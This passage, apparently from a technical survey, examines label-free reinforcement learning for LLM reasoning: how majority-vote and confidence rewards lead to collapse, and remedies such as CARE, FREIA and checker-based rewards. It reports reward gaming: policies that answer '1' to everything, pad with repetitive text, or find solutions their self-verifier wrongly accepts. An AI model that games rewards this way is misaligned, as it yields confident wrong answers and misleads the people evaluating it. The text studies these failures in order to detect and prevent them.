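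The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that training sharpens a model's choices on tasks it can already do and may produce new behaviour on tasks slightly too hard for it.

The distinction between sharpening existing abilities and adding new ones is partly one of degree. Suppose a problem takes 50 independent steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If sharpening raises the success rate of each step to 95%, it succeeds about once in 13. For anyone who can run only a few hundred attempts, that is a new ability, even though the model already got each step right most of the time.

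The strongest results for new abilities come from training with outside rewards, where a checker can reward a correct answer even when it is rare. A majority vote gives such an answer no reward. If the model gives a higher probability to the wrong version of even one of the 50 steps, sharpening makes the right version less likely, and the chance of solving the problem falls towards zero. Only learning that carries over from other problems can then make the right version the more likely one, as it did for 13 of the 66 problems where the majority answer was wrong.

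## What delays, detects or prevents collapse?

Small training sets and early stopping avoid the worst failures but also limit what a model can learn. Changes to the self-reward have brought small gains so far, and a model's answers can still agree with each other when they are wrong. The clearest improvements come from information that the model didn't produce, such as a few true answers, a second model or a program that checks results. Using such information partly gives up the original aim of training a model without labels or an outside judge.

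### Training on less

Adapting a model to a small test set is one of the safer uses of majority voting. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the majority-vote reward and the share of correct responses both rose and then levelled off. A run on DAPO-17k with the same batch size showed the usual rise and fall.

Training on the votes can also make a model more accurate than the votes themselves. In one comparison on competition problems, a vote among 1,024 responses from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, while a single response from the trained model was right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. The paper labels the test AIME 2024, but Zuo and colleagues had reported only 40.2% on AIME 2024 for the larger model after the same kind of training, so the label may be wrong.

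A model can avoid collapse and still give wrong answers. In the earlier run on 32 problems with wrong majority answers, the model improved on other competition problems, but its majority answers on the 32 stayed wrong. Anyone training on those problems to solve them would have ended up with confident wrong answers.

Ding suggests two ways to use more problems safely, but has tested neither. One is to train on a large collection in small chunks, and the other is to start with the problems on which the model is already confident. A bias the problems share might carry over from one chunk to the next and keep growing.

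Training settings can delay collapse. He and colleagues found that sampling at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0 kept majority-vote training stable for longer but lowered its peak accuracy. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic.

### Changing the self-reward

The simplest change is to take the majority votes once, before training, and use them as fixed labels throughout. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made majority-vote training more stable. A model that answers 1 to every problem earns the maximum reward if the votes are retaken during training, but almost none if the labels are fixed. The drawback is that wrong labels stay wrong. When votes are retaken, a wrong majority answer can become right during training, as happened on some of the hard MATH-500 problems discussed earlier.

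**Co-rewarding** also asks the model a rephrased version of each question. In the form He and colleagues describe, a response earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the rephrased one. Suppose the majority answer to the original coat problem is £68, but the majority answer to a version that mentions "tax on the sale price" is £66. Each answer then earns one point, so the reward favours neither the mistake nor the correct answer. If the majority answer is £68 for both wordings, £68 earns two points. A model that answers 1 to every question also earns two points every time.

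**EVOL-RL** adds a novelty term to the majority vote to counter the narrowing that voting alone can cause, according to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026). The novelty term can preserve alternative solutions, but a new solution may also be wrong.

**FREIA.** Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, let the amount of agreement decide how far to trust the vote. If a share $f_i$ of the responses to a problem give answer $i$, that answer gets the weight $w_i = f_i^2/\sum_k f_k^2$. With $M$ different answers, the group's confidence is

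$$C = 1 - \frac{H(w)}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is entropy, and $C = 1$ if there is only one answer. Each response with answer $i$ then earns

$$R_i = C\,\mathbf{1}[i \text{ is the majority answer}] + (1-C)\tanh(-\log w_i)$$

The first term rewards agreement and the second rewards rare answers. For eight responses split between two answers, the formula gives these rewards:

| Split | Confidence $C$ | Reward for majority answer | Reward for minority answer |
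|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 to 3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 6 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 8 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Huang and colleagues use the 5-to-3 split to show how FREIA can favour a correct minority. But the formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it favours a wrong minority of three by the same amount. In effect, FREIA pulls a close vote back towards an even split and reinforces a clear majority. The pull towards an even split can delay the model settling on an answer too early, but it can't reverse this once it has happened, because a unanimous group still provides no gradient.

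The second part of FREIA rescales the GRPO advantages using the skewness $S$ of the rewards in a group, which measures how lopsided they are. It multiplies positive advantages by $\sigma(-S)$ and negative ones by $\sigma(S)$. For the 6-to-2 split, the majority's advantage changes from +0.58 to +0.44 and the minority's from −1.73 to −0.42, so a rare answer gets a much weaker penalty. Genius's calibration compares the advantages of two steps, whereas FREIA's rescaling uses only the distribution of rewards within a group.

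Huang and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on MATH, with three seeds each. FREIA's average over six mathematics tests was 0.4 to 0.6 points above that of majority voting. The ablations make this small lead harder to interpret, because removing either the exploration reward or the rescaling left all three models below plain majority voting. The two parts may only work together, or the differences may depend on details of the setup.

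On MATH-500, FREIA produced more varied solutions to the same problem than majority voting did, with an average similarity of 0.62 compared with 0.76. Huang and colleagues don't report a run long enough to show whether this variety prevents collapse.

**A bonus for balanced answers.** Ding's remedy, published in October 2026, adds a training bonus that depends on the whole batch. In the model with two possible answers, + and −, the bonus is $\beta H(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of + over the problems in a batch, $\beta$ here sets the strength of the bonus, and $H$ is largest at $\bar p = 0.5$. If the model prefers + on half the problems and − on the other half, the bonus doesn't push it towards either answer, so it can become more confident on each problem. If a shared bias makes + more likely on every problem, $\bar p$ rises above 0.5 and the bonus pushes the probability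 of + back down on all of them.

The bonus overcomes the shared bias when

$$\beta > \frac{F'(z)}{4\,[p(1-p)]^2}$$

Here $p$ is the initial share of each problem's preferred answer and $F'(z)$ is the slope of the drift described earlier. The threshold is 0.46 at $p = 0.6$ and never exceeds 0.5. In simulations with $\beta$ of 0.5 or more and up to 8,192 problems, no run collapsed, and accuracy stayed near the level expected from sharpening each problem separately.

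In the small Transformer, the bonus prevented collapse to a single answer but did not preserve accuracy. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs ended with the same answer to nearly every input. With $\beta$ at 0.5, 1 or 2, none of 24 runs did, but accuracy on new problems still fell from 82% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The network gave both answers about equally often and with high confidence, but it followed an arbitrary rule unrelated to the task.

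Ding's explanation is that shared parameters can move many problems together in more than one way. One change pushes every problem towards +, while another pushes half towards + and half towards −, depending on an irrelevant feature of the input. The second change keeps the answers balanced, so the bonus doesn't counteract it. In the untrained network, the strongest balanced change was about a third as strong as the uniform one. Suppressing the uniform change gave the balanced one time to grow.

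The bonus would also be hard to apply to ordinary mathematics because it assumes that the correct answers are balanced, and nobody knows in advance how often 1 or 12 should be the answer in a batch of competition problems.

### A few well-chosen labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested directly whether wrong votes cause collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models with majority-vote rewards, leaving out every problem where the vote was wrong. These runs stayed stable, while runs that included those problems improved briefly and then collapsed. Identifying the wrong votes required the true answers, so this filter can't be used as it stands in training without labels.

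Their remedy, called CARE, obtains true answers for only a fifth of the problems and tries to choose the most useful ones. Let $A$ be the list of GRPO advantages that the true answer would give to $G$ responses, and $\tilde A$ the list that the vote gives. The value of a label is the distance between them:

$$d = \|A - \tilde A\|_2$$

In the earlier group of eight responses to the coat problem, three give £68, two give the correct answer of £66 and three give other wrong answers. Scoring by the vote gives the £68 responses an advantage of +1.29 and the £66 responses −0.77. Scoring by the true answer would give them −0.58 and +1.73. The distance between the two sets of advantages is 4.8, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight responses.

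In the simplest case, when the responses' gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine between the true update and the voted one is $1 - d^2/(2G)$. For the coat problem the cosine is −0.45, so the voted update moves the model partly in the wrong direction.

The distance also shows when a label is useless. If all eight responses give the same wrong answer, every advantage is zero whether rewards come from the vote or the true answer, so $d = 0$. A label can therefore help only if it is added while at least some responses to the problem are still correct.

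Computing $d$ requires the label, so CARE estimates $d$ with a small classifier. A second small classifier estimates whether the vote is right. The inputs to both include the model's internal activations, the response lengths and how the answers are split. CARE keeps the votes rated most likely to be right, requests labels for the remaining problems with the highest predicted $d$, and discards the rest. The requested labels also train the classifiers. At the best setting for the 4-billion-parameter model, CARE kept 25% of the votes, requested labels for 20% of the problems and discarded the other 55%.

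The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests for models trained on problems from DAPO-17k.

| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B-Base (%) | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority vote | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% labels chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% labels chosen by the true distance, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
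| CARE, 20% labels | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority voting and full supervision. Labelling randomly chosen problems barely helped, because the wrong votes on the other problems remained in the training data. CARE also beat the version that chose which problems to label using perfect knowledge of the distance, since that version kept the wrong votes too. The rival methods also improved when Wang and colleagues removed all the votes and trained only on the labelled fifth. Discarding doubtful votes therefore seems to matter at least as much as adding labels.

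Labeling a fifth of DAPO-17k still requires about 3,500 answers for each pass through the data. Wang and colleagues also define success by the best checkpoint in a run, and finding that checkpoint requires more labels. If the table follows this definition, the majority-vote scores already include the benefit of stopping at the right moment, and CARE still scores higher.

### A second model as the judge

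Gorbett and Shirazi replace the model's confidence in its own response with a second model's confidence in it. Their method, CME-GRPO, rewards each token with the log-probability the second model assigns to it. Because the second model is frozen, its scoring can't drift with the policy.

If $\pi$ is the policy and $\phi$ the second model, the expected log-probability of a whole response is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \phi(y \mid x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \phi) - H(\pi)$$

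Raising this quantity brings the policy closer to the second model, which helps if that model is better at the task. But it also lowers the policy's entropy. Without other constraints, the best policy would always write the response to which the second model assigns the highest probability. Repetitive text is easy for other models to predict too, so the policy can still raise this quantity by repeating itself.

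The experiments covered open-ended instructions, not mathematics. Two language-model judges compared responses to 805 prompts before and after training. The trained Qwen2.5-0.5B policy won 70.0% of comparisons when the second model was Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model from another family. It won 63.0% when it supplied its own reward and 55.8% when the second model had random weights. The second model's knowledge therefore helps, but Qwen2.5-0.5B achieved more than half of the gain over 50% with its own reward.

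Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse, but they trained only small models and did not test long runs. It is an open question whether another model's confidence would reward correct mathematics any better than the policy's own.

CME-GRPO needs no labels for its prompts, but it isn't strictly self-training because the policy learns from a second, instruction-tuned model.

### Problems with answers that are easy to check

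Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, and He et al. give several examples. LADDER trains a model to find antiderivatives, which can take ingenuity, while a program checks each proposed answer numerically at a few points. In Absolute Zero, a model generates programming tasks, and code execution produces the reference solutions and tests the answers. Neither method needs human answers, but both use a checker outside the model, so a wrong answer fails the check even if the model gives it every time.

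Such checkers exist for only some subjects, and a faulty program can pass a finite set of tests. Yang and colleagues warn that when the model also writes the problems, those problems are useful only if they remain varied, solvable and relevant, and a checker guarantees none of these.

Unlabelled text can also supply an outside signal. RPT, which He and colleagues also review, rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of an existing document. The document already contains the answer, so no one has to label it, although a person usually wrote it.

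**Countdown** is an arithmetic puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 4 and 25 and a target of 88, one solution is $(25 - 3) \times 4$. He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 of these puzzles and compared three rewards: the model's own verdict on its solution, the average log-probability of the response, and an exact scoring program.

In the self-verification runs, the model apparently earned a reward whenever it judged its own solution to be "True". The paper's account of this reward is ambiguous, because it mentions the scoring program when describing how rewards were computed. But it also calls the model's verdict the "proxy reward used during training". The results support this reading, since the reward agreed with the scoring program only part of the time, which would be impossible if the program had supplied it.

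He and colleagues treat self-verification as an external reward because checking is easier than solving. The model still produces the verdict, so it is an intrinsic reward as defined at the start. The experiment tests whether a self-reward works better when the model can judge its answers reliably. It did for this puzzle, and both models became more accurate than with the log-probability reward. The verdict's agreement with the exact program dropped at around step 200, as the policy found solutions that the verdict wrongly accepted, but it then recovered and stayed above 50% while true accuracy kept rising.

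An agreement rate above 50% is weak evidence that the model checked its solutions carefully. If it solved 60% of the puzzles and called every solution correct, its verdicts would agree with the program's 60% of the time. The continued rise in true accuracy is better evidence.

The wording of the verification prompt also mattered. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with the more detailed of two prompts, which told it to reject malformed expressions and not to search for its own solution. The version that could already follow instructions learned with both prompts and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Since Countdown has simple rules and short solutions, these results may not carry over to long mathematical arguments, where errors are much harder for models to spot.

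### Noticing a failing run

The intrinsic reward can't be used to detect collapse, because a model that answers 1 to every problem scores as well as one that solves them all. Other measurements can distinguish some collapsed models from working ones without labels, but each misses some failures.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Guesses that replace reasoning | Full-length solutions with wrong answers |
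| Repeated text | Padding that raises average confidence | Short, confident guesses |
| Token entropy | Unusually fast loss of variety | Random text around a fixed answer |
| Variety of answers across problems | The same answer to every problem | Varied answers that follow a wrong rule |
| KL divergence from the starting model | A sudden change in behaviour | Whether the change is good or bad |
| Share of readable answers | Loss of the required format | Well-formatted mistakes |

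The most useful measurements depend on the reward. A log-probability reward tends to encourage repetition, so repeated text is the obvious thing to track. With majority voting, the variety of answers across problems is more informative. If 100 unrelated problems used to produce 80 different answers and now produce five, something has gone wrong, even if the correct answers are unknown. A program could also compare the last result in the working with the final answer, which would have caught the model that worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0.

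Most of these checks would miss Ding's balanced failure. The network gave the two answers about equally often, and its confidence looked like that of a successful run. Only a comparison with true labels showed that its accuracy had fallen to chance.

A small set of labelled problems from the training set fills this gap by showing how often the votes are right. This makes it possible to evaluate the quality of the feedback separately from the model's ability, as Yang and colleagues recommend. It can also give early warning of collapse. In Wang and colleagues' runs, vote accuracy declined steadily before performance fell sharply.

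The check set doesn't have to be large. With 200 problems and an accuracy near 50%, one measurement has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a fall of ten points between two checkpoints would usually be noticeable. Detecting smaller declines takes more problems or several responses to each. Someone who uses the set to pick the best checkpoint also needs a separate test set, because the highest score is likely to be inflated by chance. Among eight equally good checkpoints with independent errors, the one with the highest score would appear about five points better than it is.

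These labels never enter the reward, but they determine which version of the model is kept. A method that uses them to decide when to stop training is therefore only partly label-free. It needs 200 answers instead of thousands, and it can keep the early gains and avoid the later losses, but it can't make the improvement last longer.

### Collapse as a test of a model

He and colleagues also use collapse to predict which models will gain most from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Gains vary widely between models, and measuring them usually requires the full training run. Their proposed test, the Model Collapse Step, takes less compute. A developer trains each model with majority voting and records the step at which reward accuracy, the agreement between voted and true rewards, falls below 1%. Models that collapse later should benefit more from ordinary reinforcement learning.

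The experiment covered seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that took longer to collapse gained more on AIME 2024 when trained for one pass through DAPO-17k with true answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains better than the difference between its pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of a model's hidden ability.

To make the test faster, He and colleagues chose settings that speed up collapse, with updates on single examples. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. They estimate that these runs generated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for fully training all seven models. The estimate assumes 32 problems per step. With the 64 used elsewhere in the study, the reduction would be 2.8-fold instead of 5.6-fold.

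The evidence is still limited. Three of the models collapsed almost immediately and four lasted more than 100 steps, so the test clearly separates these two groups but may not reliably rank the models within each. The gains also come from a single competition with 30 problems.

He et al. describe the test as needing no true answers, which is correct for the training, but measuring reward accuracy does require them. A few hundred labelled problems would probably be enough to detect a fall below 1%. A label-free version could record when the model starts giving the same answer to most problems, but it would work only for models that fail in that way.
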